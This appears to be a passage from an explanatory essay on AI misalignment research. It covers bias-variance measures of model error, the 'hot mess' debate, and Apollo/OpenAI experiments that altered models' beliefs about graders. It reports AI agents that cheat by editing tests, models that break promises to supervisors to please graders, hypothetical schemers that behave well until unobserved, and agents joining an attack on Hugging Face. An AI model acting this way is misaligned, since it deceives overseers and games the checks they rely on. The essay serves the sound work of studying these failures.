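Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. If a model always answers 12, its squared error is 4, all from bias. If it answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half, its average squared error is also 4, but all from variance. If it alternates between 11 and 13, its average squared error is 5, with 4 from bias and 1 from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 20% in this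 last case.

Hägele and colleagues kept each trained model fixed and varied only the random sampling of its answers and, on some tests, the examples in its prompt. The variation they measured therefore differs from the variation between repeated training runs.

Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions usually take longer, so the team also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were about as accurate but much less consistent.

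Larger versions of the Qwen3 model made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy. A model can become more accurate while its errors become less consistent, because consistency here depends on the share of error due to variance. If bias² falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance falls from 0.2 to 0.1, total error drops from 0.6 to 0.2, but the share due to variance rises from a third to a half.

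The same happened when Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate each step of an optimiser as it moved towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. But they believe the scoring on their tasks matched what people wanted. Where scoring doesn't match, they worry that bias from the wrong objective will dominate as models become more capable. The incidents METR studied are closer to this second case, because the agents could score higher by cheating. We therefore can't infer from Hägele and colleagues' main result how consistent reward hacking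 will be.

### Objections to the split

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post by RobertM, objects that variance's share of a model's error doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 makes almost no errors, but nearly all of its error counts as "incoherent". Conversely, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that the paper excludes by assumption schemers, which behave well until they see an opportunity.

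In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true once the schemer acts, but while it behaves well in a test, it makes no unusual errors, so neither bias nor variance reveals it.

The researchers accepted some of the criticism and revised their blog post about the work. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. An agent can be inconsistent across attempts but consistent within one. Suppose it decides to cheat in one run out of ten, then spends hours following a careful plan to do so. Comparing the ten runs would make this failure look inconsistent, although the agent pursued a clear aim throughout the run in which it cheated.

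*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short answers. For many questions, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, whereas a long one could lead to any of them. Anyone who reasoned at length about such a question would then give more varied answers, so the result might reflect the questions rather than the models. The correlation would still hold, so a developer could expect less consistent errors from longer answers, but couldn't assume that shortening a model's reasoning would make its errors more consistent.

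### Forecasting with rates and with targets

The best way to forecast errors that vary at random from one attempt to the next is to measure how often they occur. Suppose an agent fails at random on 2% of test attempts, and the tasks in use resemble those in the test. A developer can then expect about 20 failures in 1,000 attempts. Running the agent three times on each task and taking the majority result lowers the failure rate to about 0.12%, because at least two of the three independent runs have to fail. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged.

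Suppose another agent also fails on 2% of test tasks, but only because it cheats whenever it can edit the tests. Running it three times doesn't help, because it cheats every time. The 2% rate is also a poor guide to how often it will fail in a new workplace. If the agent can edit the tests in 40% of the tasks there, it will fail on 40% of them. To predict this, the developer has to find out what the agent is aiming at and when that aim conflicts with the task. Knowing this also lets them predict what kind of failure to expect.

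Rates can also mislead when agents influence one another. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's discovery affected what hundreds of others did. METR counted 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. If an analyst had tested such agents separately and found that 5% would take part in an attack, they might have expected about 27 participants instead of more than 480.

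Developers may need both methods, since current models seem to fail in both ways. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes these models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like "fitness-seeking", a group of motives, including reward-seeking, that centre on performing well in training and evaluations.

### Changing what the model believes about its grader

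The most direct way to distinguish the explanations is to keep the task the same and change what the model believes the grader rewards. Its behaviour should change if it seeks reward, but not if it pursues a proxy or follows habits unrelated to the grader.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to test whether a model pursues reward, because the model may not believe the statement or may recognise the test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. It gave the answer expected of a model that ignores graders, even though it was trying to satisfy them.

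Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of documents they had written, such as invented articles. One set implied that graders reward completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced the same programming task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

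They applied this method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward task completion | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

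The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. This is hard to explain if it only wanted to complete tasks or had a fixed habit of breaking promises. The 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the main effect was that it broke far fewer promises when it believed graders reward honesty. That would make sense if it already assumed graders care about finished tasks.

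An alternative explanation is that later versions absorb documents better. Højmark and colleagues tested this with neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents contrasted two parties other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training. The trend varied in strength between tasks, but the comparison makes it unlikely that later versions just obey documents more in general.

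Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, before and after reward-hacking training. The training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. This supports their explanation of the Anthropic study, that models trained to cheat come to treat the grader's approval as a target.

The o3 results fit Christiano's expectation that more training would favour reasoning about graders. They don't refute Turner's argument, because he had restricted it to exclude much of what a language model brings to reinforcement learning. The results could also come from a more sophisticated habit, such as "in programming tasks, do whatever the grader scores highly". A model with that habit would look like a reward-seeker in these experiments but might behave quite differently in a conversation.

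The method also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. *The behavioral selection model* describes an "honest test" that could help, in which developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful behaviour. A model that pursues reward for its own sake accepts, even if it can predict that the developers will then try to train the behaviour away. A model that aims to keep its influence refuses, to avoid being found out. But a model that shares its developers' intentions also refuses, so the test can't distinguish between these last two.

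The promise experiment changed what the grader rewarded, but both copies still believed there was a grader. A further version could train one copy on documents saying that nobody scores this kind of task and the other on documents saying that a grader does. If the two then behaved alike, habits or a proxy would explain the behaviour better than a desire for reward. If they behaved differently, the difference would be direct evidence of how the model acts when it thinks nobody is scoring the task.
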